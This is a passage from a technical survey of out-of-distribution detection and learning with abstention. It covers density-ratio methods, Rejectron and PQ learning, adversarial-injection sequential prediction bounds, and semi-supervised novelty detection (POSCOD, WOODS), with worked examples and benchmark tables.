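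Zhang and colleagues object that this choice is arbitrary. If we replace one particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails with the sequence of 100 heads, the set stays the same size and becomes slightly more probable. Which set is better depends on the outlier distribution g. If outliers are equally likely to be any sequence, a density threshold is optimal and should accept 100 heads. If outliers come from a jammed machine that always gives heads, rejecting that sequence catches all of them and almost never rejects an in-distribution input.

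They also prove that, except in degenerate cases, every detector that reduces an input to a single score does no better than chance against some outlier distribution that differs from p_I. In one of their examples, ID inputs follow a round bell curve in the plane, and the outliers are the same points with signs flipped where needed so that both coordinates have the same sign. The ID density depends only on distance from the centre, which the flips do not change, so any density threshold with a tpr of 0.5 also has an fpr of 0.5. Accepting only points whose coordinates have opposite signs gives the same tpr but an fpr of 0.

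When there is overlap, a wrong model can detect outliers better than the true density. Zhang and colleagues treated one trained image model as the true distribution and briefly trained a second model on samples from it. The outliers were pictures of celebrities' faces. The true density ranked a random ID image above a random outlier 96% of the time, and the second model did so 98% of the time, although it fitted the ID data less well.

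Zhang and colleagues prefer to explain the failures on images as errors in the models' density estimates. They think it reasonable to suppose that the distribution of CIFAR-10 images would never produce a house number, so the true density there is 0. Such an error can have little effect on average log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly over a million images and outliers over 10,000 others. A model that moves 1% of its probability from the ID images to the outliers gives each outlier a higher probability than any ID image. Yet 99% of the images it generates are valid, and its average log-likelihood on ID data is 0.01 below that of the true distribution.

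One objection to Le Lan and Dinh is that a density of 0 stays 0 in every coordinate system, so a perfect density model does separate outliers from ID inputs if outliers never fall where ID inputs can. Le Lan and Dinh answer that the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes both densities positive everywhere. An outlier's ID density might still be extremely small, but modest changes of scale compound across an image's many coordinates. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, a representation that shrinks every coordinate 7% more around one image than around another changes their relative density by a factor of more than 10⁹⁶.

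The reply also requires a model that is perfect at the edge of the ID data. As the gap worlds showed, ID samples alone may not reveal where that edge is.

### Justifying the reference measure

The coordinate objection applies when we choose a representation arbitrarily, but domain knowledge sometimes gives us a good reason for the choice. For example, if a loose wire makes a meter return every reading on its scale with equal probability, the outliers are uniform in the reading, not in its square. Using such knowledge means making an assumption about p_O.

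Le Lan and Dinh recommend making the claim explicit by comparing the ID density with a *background* density that represents anomalies. For the background, researchers have used models of images in general, models trained on perturbed ID data and the distribution implied by an image compressor. The ratio of the two densities is the same in every coordinate system. Zhang and colleagues note that it gives the optimal test if the background matches the outliers, but that optimizing for those outliers worsens performance on others.

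A guarantee still holds if the background distribution only approximately matches the outlier distribution. If the outlier density is at most M times the background density everywhere, a selector that accepts a fraction v of the background accepts at most a fraction Mv of outliers. For example, with M = 5, a selector that accepts 1% of the background accepts at most 5% of outliers.

### Learning from positive examples and a reference sample

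The background can also be known only through samples, without a formula. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) study binary classification when every training example is positive but errors count on both positive and negative inputs. This problem arises with medical records that list confirmed cases of a disease but no confirmed healthy patients. In outlier detection, the positives are the ID inputs and the negatives are the outliers. Without further assumptions, positive examples are not enough to learn even rules that accept everything on one side of a line in the plane.

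Lee and colleagues add samples from a reference distribution D. Write D* for the distribution of inputs in use. They assume that D* is *smooth* relative to D, meaning that for every region S,

D*(S) ≤ D(S)^(1/q)/σ,

where q ≥ 1 and σ, between 0 and 1, are known constants. A region that is rare under D then cannot be very common in use. If half of D consists of inputs like those in use and the other half is irrelevant, the condition holds with q = 1 and σ = 1/2.

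If some rule in H classifies every input in use correctly, any class of finite VC dimension d becomes learnable. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed from each source is at most about

(d + log(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q).

With ε = 0.05 and σ = 1/2, the denominator multiplies the requirement by 1,600 when q = 1 and by 2.56 million when q = 2.

The algorithm again looks for the rule that accepts the fewest reference samples while accepting nearly all the positive ones. A single search can fail if D contains irrelevant inputs, meaning ones that never occur in use. Suppose 30% of reference samples resemble ID inputs, 20% resemble outliers and 50% are irrelevant, and H contains two rules. The correct rule accepts the ID inputs and the irrelevant ones, or 80% of the reference samples. The other accepts the ID inputs and the outliers, or 50%, so the search picks it.

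Lee and colleagues therefore repeat the search on the part of the input space where the previous result might still be wrong. In this example, the second search discards the irrelevant samples, which the first rule already rejects. Among the remaining samples, the correct rule accepts only 60% and the other accepts all of them, so the search now picks the correct rule. The final detector accepts an input only if the rules from all the searches accept it. Here it accepts only the ID inputs, which neither rule in H does on its own.

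A developer unsure which reference distribution to use can mix several candidates, as long as at least one is suitable. With five candidates and q = 1, mixing divides σ by five, so the bound on the sample size grows 25-fold.

Finding the best rule can still take too much computation. Lee and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time depends on how well low-degree polynomials approximate the rules in H under D. For a Gaussian D and rules that depend on only a few directions in the input space, *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) defines an exponent that governs the amount of computation required, and uses it to design algorithms and prove lower bounds.

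The reference distribution D must cover every kind of outlier that is common in use. If 10% of inputs in use are scans of a disease that never appears under D, no σ satisfies the smoothness condition. Coverage alone is not enough when outliers overlap with ID inputs. In the ten worlds of the direct proof, where half of the inputs are outliers, a D spread evenly over the ten values satisfies the condition with q = 1 and σ = 0.18. But samples from D look the same in every world, so a learner cannot use them to tell which value the outliers take.

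## When outliers have a correct label

The ten worlds of the direct proof are hard only because an accepted outlier counts against the selector regardless of the label the classifier gives it. If correctly labeled outliers did not count against the selector, a classifier that labels every value correctly could answer every input in all ten worlds without error.

Whether an outlier has a correct label depends on the task. A scan of a disease outside the hospital program's set of labels has no correct label in that program, but if a program only marks scans as normal or abnormal, the correct label is "abnormal". Suppose a single rule f gives the correct label, 0 or 1, for every input, ID or outlier, and f belongs to a known class H. There is still no penalty for refusing an outlier and still a penalty for refusing an ID input, and a wrong answer is an error on either kind of input.

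Under this assumption, overlap between outliers and ID inputs helps the developer. If no input is more than M times as common among outliers as among ID inputs, a classifier that errs on a fraction ε of ID inputs errs on at most a fraction Mε of outliers. The difficult inputs are now those that rarely or never appear in ID data.

### Answering only where all consistent rules agree

Some rules in H, including f, label every training example correctly. If they all give an input the same label, that label must be right. If they disagree, the program can abstain.

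Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, built a learner on this principle. They call a learner *reliable* if the program it produces never misclassifies an input. A program that always answers "I don't know" is reliable but useless, so they also require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program gives this answer on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution. In one of their examples, a program learns who counts as a dependent under simplified US tax rules. If a taxpayer supports a great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, the training cases may not determine whether she is a dependent, and the program should answer "I don't know".

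The guarantee against errors applies to each input separately, so it holds for any test distribution and even for inputs that an adversary picks after reading the program's code. Only the share of ID inputs that the program refuses depends on the distribution.

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) proves that no other strategy that rules out errors can answer more often. If a strategy answers at an input where two consistent rules disagree, its answer is wrong under one of them, and the training data do not show which one is f. The result holds even if only errors on the training distribution count, because the disputed input could have a small probability under that distribution and still be missing from the sample.

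For a finite class H and n examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability at least 1 − δ the strategy refuses at most a fraction

(|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n

of ID inputs. With 1,000 rules, about 14,000 examples are enough to accept 95% of ID inputs with probability 99%. Ordinary learning needed only 231 in the earlier calculation, because it has to return just one rule and can tolerate many slightly wrong ones. Under the agreement strategy, a thousand rules that each differ from f on a different 0.1% of ID inputs put every input in dispute. The bound is tight up to constant factors, and the class that shows this contains rules that each label a single point 1.

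The strategy can do worse when the class of classifiers is infinite. Suppose the ID inputs lie on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, and a straight line between the arcs separates the 0s from the 1s. The arc bulges beyond the straight segment between any two neighbouring examples, so some line that fits all the data cuts off the unseen points there. The strategy therefore refuses every new ID input with probability 1, however large the sample. For easier distributions, such as any finite mixture of Gaussians, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the share of ID inputs it refuses tends to 0 as the sample grows.

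For linear rules, the program can decide whether to abstain without listing all the lines that fit the data. It adds the new input to the training set, once with label 0 and once with label 1, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the two classes. If both checks succeed, it abstains.

### Thresholds and intervals

A threshold rule on a line answers 1 if x is less than some number a, and 0 otherwise. All the rules that fit the training data agree except in the gap between the largest example with label 1 and the smallest with label 0. With n training examples, the probability that the gap contains more than 2.5% of ID inputs on a given side of the true threshold is at most e^(−0.025n). Therefore, 212 examples are enough to accept 95% of ID inputs with probability 99%, the same number as for the convex hull on a line.

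Outside the gap, the program classifies every input correctly, including outliers far from all the training data. This requires no assumption about p_O and no sample of outliers. So for thresholds, abstention becomes learnable from ID data alone once we drop the premise that the selector should reject every outlier.

The agreement strategy can refuse most ID inputs when the possible rules are interval rules, which answer 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it. Suppose ID inputs are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the developer has 100 examples, all labeled 0. At least 900 numbers are missing from the sample. Let x be one of them. The rule that labels everything 0 fits the data, and so does the rule that labels only x as 1. These rules disagree at x, so either answer could be wrong. The agreement strategy must therefore refuse every missing number, which means refusing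 at least 90% of ID inputs.

This ambiguity hardly matters in ordinary learning. If f assigns the label 1 to at most one number, a program that always answers 0 is wrong on at most 0.1% of ID inputs. But when the program is in use, every input may be that one number, and then all its answers are wrong.

A required tpr of 0.9 forces the developer to take this risk. The acceptance probabilities of the 1,000 numbers must add up to at least 900, and the numbers in the sample contribute at most 100. The missing numbers must therefore have an average acceptance probability of at least 800/900, or about 0.89. The program answers at some missing number x with at least that probability, and under one of the two rules at least half of those answers are wrong. If every input in use equals x, the error rate under that rule is at least 44%.

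As with the million values earlier, no sample size fixed in advance is enough for every range of numbers. Intervals therefore can't be learned from ID data alone, even though the class has VC dimension 2 and always contains a correct rule.

### What unlabelled inputs add

Suppose the developer also records 100 unlabeled inputs during use, and 60 of them equal 437, a number missing from the training sample. The developer still doesn't know the label of 437, but refusing it rejects only 0.1% of ID inputs and removes the risk of error on most inputs in use.

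The same idea works for intervals in general. Suppose there are n training examples, all with label 0, and n unlabelled inputs recorded in use. If f labels anything 1, its interval must fit between two neighbouring training inputs. The program refuses to answer in every such gap that contains more than a fraction ε of the recorded inputs, and answers 0 everywhere else, so it errs on at most a fraction ε of the recorded inputs. It refuses fewer than 1/ε gaps, and a typical gap holds about 1/n of ID inputs, so it refuses roughly a fraction 1/(εn) of ID inputs. Choosing ε = 1/√n makes these two fractions equal. With n = 10,000, the program errs on at most 1% of the recorded inputs and refuses about 1% of ID inputs, or around 6% if the refused gaps are the ones that hold the most ID inputs.

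Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to every class of finite VC dimension. They call the task *PQ learning*, where P is the training distribution (here p_I) and Q is the distribution of inputs in use, which can be anything. The learner receives n labelled examples from p_I and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It succeeds if, for every p_I, every Q and every f in H, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1 − tpr) + err_Q ≤ ε,

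where err_Q is the probability that the program answers an input from Q and gets it wrong.

The definition limits refusals under p_I but not under Q, because the right policy may be to refuse most of Q. Limiting refusals of ID inputs also limits refusals on the part of Q that resembles the training data. For example, if a program refuses 1% of ID inputs, then the refused inputs that are at most twice as common under Q as under p_I make up at most 2% of Q.

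### Rejectron

The learning algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, called Rejectron, uses the training data and the unlabelled inputs as follows.

1. Train a classifier h in H that labels every training example correctly. Start by accepting all inputs.
2. Search H for a rule c that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with h on as many as possible of the recorded inputs that the program still accepts.
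3. If c disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the recorded inputs, refuse every input on which the two differ, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer h(x) on every input that the program still accepts.

If the training labels are all 0 and h outputs 0 everywhere, Rejectron reproduces the gap strategy for intervals. The agreement strategy abstains on an input whenever any consistent rule would label it differently, whereas Rejectron abstains only if a single consistent rule labels many recorded inputs differently from h.

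Step 2 is an ordinary training problem. The developer builds a dataset that contains each training input n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and each recorded input still accepted once with the opposite label. The rule c that step 2 requires is the one with the fewest errors on this dataset. A single disagreement with h on a training input would add n + 1 errors, more than c could avoid on all the recorded inputs together.

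Few errors remain because f itself is a candidate for c, as it agrees with h on all the training data. If the still-accepted inputs that h gets wrong made up more than a fraction ε of all recorded inputs, f would disagree with h on them and the algorithm would not have stopped.

The algorithm refuses few new ID inputs because it accepts a simple region that contains all n training inputs. The region is simple because each round removes more than a fraction ε of the recorded inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds and the region is built from only a few rules in H. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm refuses at most a fraction d/(εn) of new ID inputs, where d is the VC dimension of H.

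Balancing the two gives a bound of order √(d/n), again up to logarithms. The exact theorem sets

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n,

and shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron refuses at most a fraction ε of ID inputs and errs on at most a fraction 2ε of inputs from Q. For intervals with δ = 0.01 and n = 100,000, it refuses at most 4.5% of ID inputs and errs on at most 9% of inputs in use. With n = 1,000,000 these limits fall to 1.5% and 3.1%.

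When training and test data share a distribution, the corresponding error bound is much smaller, of order d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square root is unavoidable in PQ learning, even for a learner that knows both p_I and Q exactly. To see why, suppose that n = 10,000 and that 100 rare numbers each make up 1/10,000 of ID inputs, while inputs in use are spread evenly over these 100. All other ID inputs equal one common number. The rule f gives the label 1 to exactly one of the rare numbers, and the developer doesn't know which.

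The training sample misses about 37 of the rare numbers, and the number with label 1 is among them with probability about 0.37. If it is, refusing all the missing numbers rejects about 0.37% of ID inputs, while answering 0 on all of them gives an error rate of 1% on inputs in use. Both rates are of order 1/√n, and refusing only some of the missing numbers gives a total in between. More unlabelled inputs would not help, because the developer already knows Q.

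If an adversary can choose the m unlabelled inputs after seeing the training data, the error rate plus the share of unaltered inputs refused is at least of order √(d/min(m, n)) for some classes. Both the unlabelled sample and the training sample must therefore be large. Rejectron's guarantee holds against such an adversary, even one that knows h and the algorithm. For example, a spammer who finds one image that h misclassifies and submits it thousands of times creates the kind of cluster that step 3 removes.

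Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a variant, URejectron, that ignores the training labels. It searches for two rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many of the recorded ones, and it may refuse more inputs than necessary. In small experiments, they trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters. They tested it first on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, then on data in which an adversary had repeated letters that the classifier misread. The simplest version of URejectron was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and it refused mostly capitals and adversarial letters.

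Rejectron's guarantee requires a rule in H that labels both training and test inputs correctly. If the best rule errs on a fraction η of the training distribution and of the test distribution, no algorithm can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below order √η. For η = 0.01, √η is 0.1. The guarantee also fails if the correct labels change between training and use, as when a new law changes which images are illegal.

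### Deciding on one input at a time

A developer who runs Rejectron must collect a batch of inputs before deciding which to refuse, but many programs have to respond to each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. An adversary fixes p_I and f at the start. In each of T rounds, it either lets through a fresh input drawn from p_I (a clean round) or injects an input of its choice. The learner then answers 0 or 1, or abstains.

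After every round, the learner receives the correct label, even if it abstained. Its total error is the number of wrong answers in all rounds plus the number of abstentions in clean rounds, where the adversary did not inject the input. Abstaining on an injected input therefore adds no error. The learner is never told which rounds were clean, so it cannot calculate its own abstention error, as Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*.

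Unlike in PQ learning, the learner here has no clean training sample and does not see the test inputs in advance, but it receives the labels of the inputs it is used on.

Thresholds remain easy to learn. The learner abstains in the gap between the largest input seen with label 1 and the smallest seen with label 0, and makes no mistakes. The i-th clean input falls in this gap only if it is the largest clean input so far with label 1 or the smallest with label 0, which has probability at most 2/i. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap, so over a million rounds the learner abstains on fewer than 29 clean inputs on average, however many inputs the adversary injects. If the learner could not abstain, an adversary could keep injecting the midpoint of the gap, and the learner would be wrong about half the time.

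With intervals, a learner that answers only when it is certain may abstain on almost every clean input, as in the example with 1,000 numbers. To avoid this, it must sometimes risk a mistake, and it should do so when it would learn a lot from being wrong.

### When the learner knows the clean distribution

If the learner knows p_I, it can calculate how much it would learn from each possible label. Goel and colleagues measure this with the probability that, given the labels seen so far, every combination of labels is still possible for k fresh ID inputs. For k = 1, this is the share of ID inputs whose label is still undetermined. Their learner works through these probabilities from k = d down to k = 1, and its total error is of order d² log T.

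Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduce the number of mistakes to order d log T. They combine the probabilities into one measure of uncertainty,

Θ = 1 + βρ_1 + β²ρ_2 + … + β^d ρ_d,

where ρ_k is the probability for k inputs and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. When an input arrives, the learner calculates what Θ would become if the label were 0 and if it were 1. If both values are more than three quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value.

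If the prediction is wrong, the true label is the one with the smaller value, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. It abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β, so over T rounds it abstains on at most 2T/β clean inputs on average. For intervals over a million rounds, setting β = T gives at most 96 mistakes and, on average, at most two abstentions on clean inputs.

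### When it does not

If the learner doesn't know p_I, its error is much larger for some classes. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that the total error can be at least of order √T even when the VC dimension is 1.

The construction uses a tree in which every node has, say, 100 children. Each rule assigns label 1 to the nodes on one path down from the root and label 0 to all other nodes. The adversary divides 10,000 rounds into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the true rule's path, so exactly one of the 100 possible inputs has label 1. The next block uses the next node down that path. One block, chosen at random, is clean, and the adversary injects the inputs in all the others.

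In a round where a new child appears before the child with label 1 has been seen, answering 0 is wrong with probability at least 1/100. Abstaining carries an average penalty of 1/100, because only one block in 100 is clean and nothing in the data shows which one. Such rounds make up a constant fraction of the 10,000, so the total error is of order 100, or √T. A learner given p_I could identify the clean block and abstain without penalty in the other 99.

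Goel and colleagues had come close to this limit for classes of VC dimension 1, with an error of order √(T log T). *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. Its algorithm, AbstainBoost, runs a separate learner for each of many small sets of rounds. Each learner assumes that the rounds in its set were clean and uses them to estimate the probabilities ρ_k. This assumption is correct for at least one learner, and AbstainBoost combines all of them so that its errors are not much worse than those of a good one.

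Over T rounds, AbstainBoost makes at most about T^(3a) mistakes and T^(1−a) clean abstentions, where the developer can choose any a from 0 to 1/3. At a = 1/4, both are about T^(3/4). The bound on abstentions also contains a factor of d² and a power of log T whose value is about 80 when T is a million. The bound then exceeds the number of rounds, so it gives no useful guarantee.

In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues reduced the total to order √(dT) and proved that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor for all classes of VC dimension d. Their learner looks for sets of past inputs whose labels could be changed freely without contradicting the labels of the other inputs, and it adds up a weight for each such set, without guessing which rounds were clean. As with Θ, it predicts only if a mistake would shrink this sum by at least a quarter.

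The learner seldom abstains on clean inputs because, in any history, only a few inputs would have caused it to abstain if they had come last. Clean inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the latest one is seldom among those few. This argument requires the adversary to fix its injections in advance, because if it could react to earlier clean inputs, reordering them would change the injections too.

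The table lists the total error for each result, leaving out constant factors.

| Result | Learner knows p_I? | Class of rules | Total error | Injections may depend on earlier rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Yes | VC dimension d | d² log T | Yes |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Yes | VC dimension d | d log T | Yes |
| Goel and colleagues | No | VC dimension 1 | √(T log T) | Yes |
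| Edelman and Goel | No | Linear rules in the plane | T^(2/3), up to logarithms | Yes |
| Yu and Blanchard | No | VC dimension d | d² T^(3/4), up to logarithms | No |
| Blanchard and colleagues | No | VC dimension d | √(dT) | No |

When injections may depend on earlier rounds, Blanchard and colleagues obtain nearly the same dependence on T, but only for classes that satisfy a further condition. Linear rules in any number of dimensions satisfy it.

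### Labels after an abstention, and labels that no rule fits

In some applications, the correct label is available after every round. For example, a processor can predict which branch of a program will run next and start work on it, or wait until the condition is known. Either way, the correct branch is soon known. In other applications, the label stays hidden if the classifier abstains. Yu and Blanchard show that learning is still possible with this *censored* feedback, and Blanchard and colleagues achieve order √(dT) in this case too, if T is large enough compared with d.

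A hospital may have the opposite problem. If the program abstains, a radiologist reads the scan and supplies a label, but if the program answers, perhaps nobody checks the answer. The learner for thresholds still works in this setting, because it answers only when the answer is certain and the label would add no information. The learners that risk wrong answers fail here because they depend on feedback about their mistakes.

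All the bounds in the table also assume that some rule in H labels every input correctly. Heinzler corrected inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs and analysed a learner for thresholds when labels are randomly wrong. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, allowed the adversary to choose any labels and compared the learner's mistakes with those of the best rule in H over the same rounds.

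The method again answers only where rules agree. It uses pairs of functions, one never above a rule in H and the other never below it. Each pair answers where its two functions give the same label and abstains elsewhere. In each round, the learner follows a randomly chosen pair, with less weight on pairs that have made mistakes. With linear rules, the number of clean abstentions and the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule can both be kept to order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the dimension. Montasser proves similar guarantees for neural networks with threshold units. However, if the best rule in H is wrong in 10% of rounds, the learner can also be wrong in about 10% of them under this guarantee.

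## Which kinds of access to outliers are enough

Suppose again that the selector should refuse every outlier and that outliers may overlap with ID inputs, but that the algorithm can now learn from more than ID examples. For example, a hospital can record the scans that its program receives. If some of them show a new disease, the recordings contain information about p_O, even though nobody has marked which ones.

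### What an unlabelled mixture reveals

Let p_mix be the distribution of the recorded inputs, of which a fraction π are outliers. Dividing p_mix = (1 − π) p_I + π p_O by p_I gives

p_mix(x)/p_I(x) = π g(x) + (1 − π).

If π is above 0, the left-hand side rises whenever g does, so ranking inputs by either gives the same order. The developer has samples from both p_mix and p_I and can estimate their ratio by training an ordinary classifier to tell recorded inputs from ID examples. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, refusing the inputs with the highest ratio is the best way to detect outliers, and the developer doesn't need to know π to do it. In the ten worlds of the direct proof with π = 0.1, for example, the ratio is 1.9 at the outlier value and 0.9 at the other nine. A few hundred recorded inputs are usually enough to tell which value is the outlier.

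Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, turned this identity into a general method that does not need density estimates. A selector accepts a fraction (1 − π) tpr + π fpr of the recorded inputs. At a fixed tpr, the selector that accepts the fewest recorded inputs therefore also accepts the fewest outliers. Suppose an algorithm finds a selector whose tpr is at most ε below t and whose share of accepted recorded inputs is within η of the lowest possible in its class. Its fpr then exceeds the best in the class by at most

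[η + (1 − π) ε]/π.

For a class of finite VC dimension, ε and η both shrink roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, for any p_I and p_O. Outlier detection therefore becomes learnable relative to the best selector in the class, even when p_I and p_O overlap.

Dividing by π magnifies errors when outliers are rare, so the guarantee requires more data. At π = 0.1, errors of half a percentage point in both ε and η can raise fpr by 9.5 percentage points. Reducing π from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the required sample size by about 100. No single sample size is enough for every π above 0, because if one input in a million is an outlier, a thousand recordings will almost certainly contain none. A uniform guarantee therefore requires a known minimum for π that is above 0.

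### Why the joint task also needs the outlier share

The SCOD score adds r(x) to a multiple of g(x), so the ranking of g is not enough. Solving the identity for g and substituting it into the score gives

s(x) = r(x) + [α t/((1 − α) π)] p_mix(x)/p_I(x) − constant.

The constant lowers every score equally, so it only shifts the threshold λ. The factor 1/π sets the weight of the ratio relative to r(x).

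In world 2 of the three-region example, the best selector accepts A and C and refuses B. If 10% of the recorded inputs are outliers, the ratio is 1.17 in B and 1.05 in C. A developer who wrongly believes that half of the inputs are outliers gives the difference between these ratios a fifth of its proper weight. B's lower error rate then outweighs that difference, so B gets a lower score than C, and the selector accepts a third of B instead of C. This raises the objective from 0.137 to 0.174. Any guess for π above about 27% has the same effect.

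### When the data determine the outlier share

Even unlimited data may not determine π. Suppose a clinic sees ten equally common patterns on its ID scans, while among the recorded scans x_1 makes up 19% and each other pattern 9%. One explanation is that 10% of the recorded scans are outliers, all equal to x_1. Another is that half of them come from a second clinic and all count as outliers. A new disease accounts for a fifth of that clinic's scans and always produces x_1, and the other four fifths follow p_I. Both explanations fit the recorded frequencies exactly.

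The best selector can depend on which explanation is right. Let α = 0.2 and t = 0.9, and suppose h mislabels x_2 60% of the time and makes no other errors. The selector can refuse one pattern completely, and the table gives the SCOD objective for two choices.

| Selector | 10% of recorded scans are outliers | 50% of recorded scans are outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse x_1 | **0.053** | 0.197 |
| Refuse x_2 | 0.200 | **0.184** |

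For α strictly between 0 and 1, the SCOD problem is therefore still unlearnable over all pairs of distributions, even if the developer knows p_I and p_mix exactly. The developer must also know π or assume something about the outliers. This difficulty does not arise when α = 1, because refusing x_1 is then best under both explanations.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott exclude the second explanation by requiring p_O to be *proper*, meaning it is not itself a mixture containing p_I. They prove that whenever p_mix differs from p_I, exactly one explanation has proper outliers, the one with the smallest π. If both distributions have densities, p_O is proper when g(x) comes arbitrarily close to 0 somewhere among the ID inputs. The smallest value of p_mix/p_I is then 1 − π. In the clinic this value is 0.9, so π = 0.1.

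This condition is much weaker than disjoint supports, because outliers may overlap with most ID inputs as long as they are almost absent from some part of the ID inputs. A small violation also does little harm. In the three-region example, g is never below 0.083, so the outliers are not proper. If the true π were 10%, the developer would infer 9.2% and give g about 9% too much weight, but the best selector would stay the same in both worlds.

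To estimate π from samples, one can use any selector. It accepts at least a fraction (1 − π) tpr of the recorded inputs, so

π ≥ 1 − (share of recorded inputs accepted)/tpr.

If a selector accepts 90% of ID inputs but only 81% of recorded inputs, then at least 10% of the recorded inputs are outliers. Blanchard, Lee and Scott search increasingly rich classes of selectors for the one that gives the highest lower bound on π, the fraction of recorded inputs that are outliers, and allow for sampling error. The resulting estimate converges to π for all proper outliers.

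They also prove that the data can't provide a useful upper bound on π without further assumptions. Outliers might follow p_I exactly except that they never take one value, which makes up a millionth of ID inputs. They are then proper, but samples of a few thousand would look the same whether π were 0 or 0.5. Likewise, if the second clinic never produces some extremely rare ID pattern, its scans count as proper outliers, but samples of moderate size still fit both explanations. So for proper outliers, the developer can approach the best SCOD selector as the samples grow, but no sample size fixed in advance is enough for all distributions.

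### POSCOD

Franc and colleagues combine these ideas in an algorithm called POSCOD, which takes labelled ID examples and an unlabelled mixture.

1. Train h on the ID examples, and use its label probabilities to estimate r(x).
2. Pool m ID inputs with n recorded inputs, and mark each one with the sample it came from.
3. Train a second classifier to predict this mark from the input.
4. Derive π from the fitted classifier, and then g(x), up to a constant that does not affect the ranking.
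5. Combine r(x) and g(x) into the optimal score, and set its threshold on the ID examples.

The third step needs an unusual model. Recorded inputs include ID inputs, so even where outliers never fall, an input may have come from either sample. If m = n and half of the recorded inputs are outliers, the probability that an input came from the ID sample is never above 2/3. Ordinary logistic regression allows this probability to approach 1. Franc and colleagues use a *corrected sigmoid* instead,

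P(ID sample | x) = 1/(1 + a + e^(w(x))),

where w(x) is a linear function of the network's internal features and training also fits the number a. The probability can't exceed 1/(1 + a), and the correct value of a is (n/m)(1 − π), so a fitted a reveals π. With m = n, for example, a = 0.5 means that π = 0.5.

POSCOD assumes that the outliers are proper and that the corrected sigmoid describes the data well. The sigmoid is exact if the features of ID inputs and outliers follow bell curves with the same shape but different centres, though it may also fit other data. Outliers must also follow the same distribution p_O in the recordings and in later use. The share of outliers can change, because the SCOD objective does not depend on it.

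Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD with a network already trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. For each of five collections of outliers, they trained only a new final layer to estimate g. Half of the inputs in the training mixture were outliers. They used the same measure as in their test of the optimal score, and lower values are better. For each collection, the last row of the table gives the best result among the usable methods that had no outlier data.

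| Method | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSCOD | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |
| The same with an ordinary sigmoid | 7.28 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 5.33 | 7.22 |
| POSCOD's estimate of g alone | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 | 13.19 | 15.65 |
| Best method without outlier data | 16.99 | 12.96 | 6.76 | 6.95 | 8.66 |

The mixture helped most on SSB-hard, the collection of 980 unfamiliar categories. The estimate of g was useful only when combined with r. On four of the five collections, the estimate of g alone did worse than the best method that used no outlier data.

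These gains depend on a favourable set-up. Franc and colleagues randomly split each collection of outlier images in half, using one half in the training mixture and the other for testing. The experiment shows that POSCOD can learn from unmarked outliers, but it does not test POSCOD on a kind of outlier missing from the training mixture. The mixture also contained many more outliers than most developers would expect. When Franc and colleagues reduced the outliers' share to 10%, the result on SSB-hard was 17.20, no better than without outlier data, while the result on iNaturalist was still 4.54.

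### When later outliers differ from the recorded ones

Suppose the clinic's recorded outliers all equal x_1, and a different disease later produces x_2. A selector trained on the recordings refuses x_1 and accepts everything else, so it accepts every new outlier. A selector that accepts at random with the same tpr would accept only 90% of them.

The theorem still applies when the developer has recordings of earlier outliers, if those recordings carry no information about which value the later outliers will take. The direct proof requires only that the training data have the same distribution in all ten worlds, and such recordings meet this condition. The algorithm therefore fails on some later outlier distribution, however many recordings the developer has.

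*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of such a change. Its method, WOODS, trains a single network to accept as few recorded inputs as possible while keeping its classification loss and the share of ID inputs it refuses below set limits. The ID data were CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and outliers made up 10% of the mixture. The training outliers came from the same collection as the test outliers in one set of tests, and from a collection of 300,000 miscellaneous images in another.

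The table gives the percentage of outliers accepted when the selector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It includes two detectors that use no outlier data. Mahalanobis measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, and Energy is the score that WOODS adjusts.

| Test outliers | WOODS, same collection | WOODS, miscellaneous images | Mahalanobis | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
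| House numbers | 0.5 | 71.7 | 57.5 | 85.8 |
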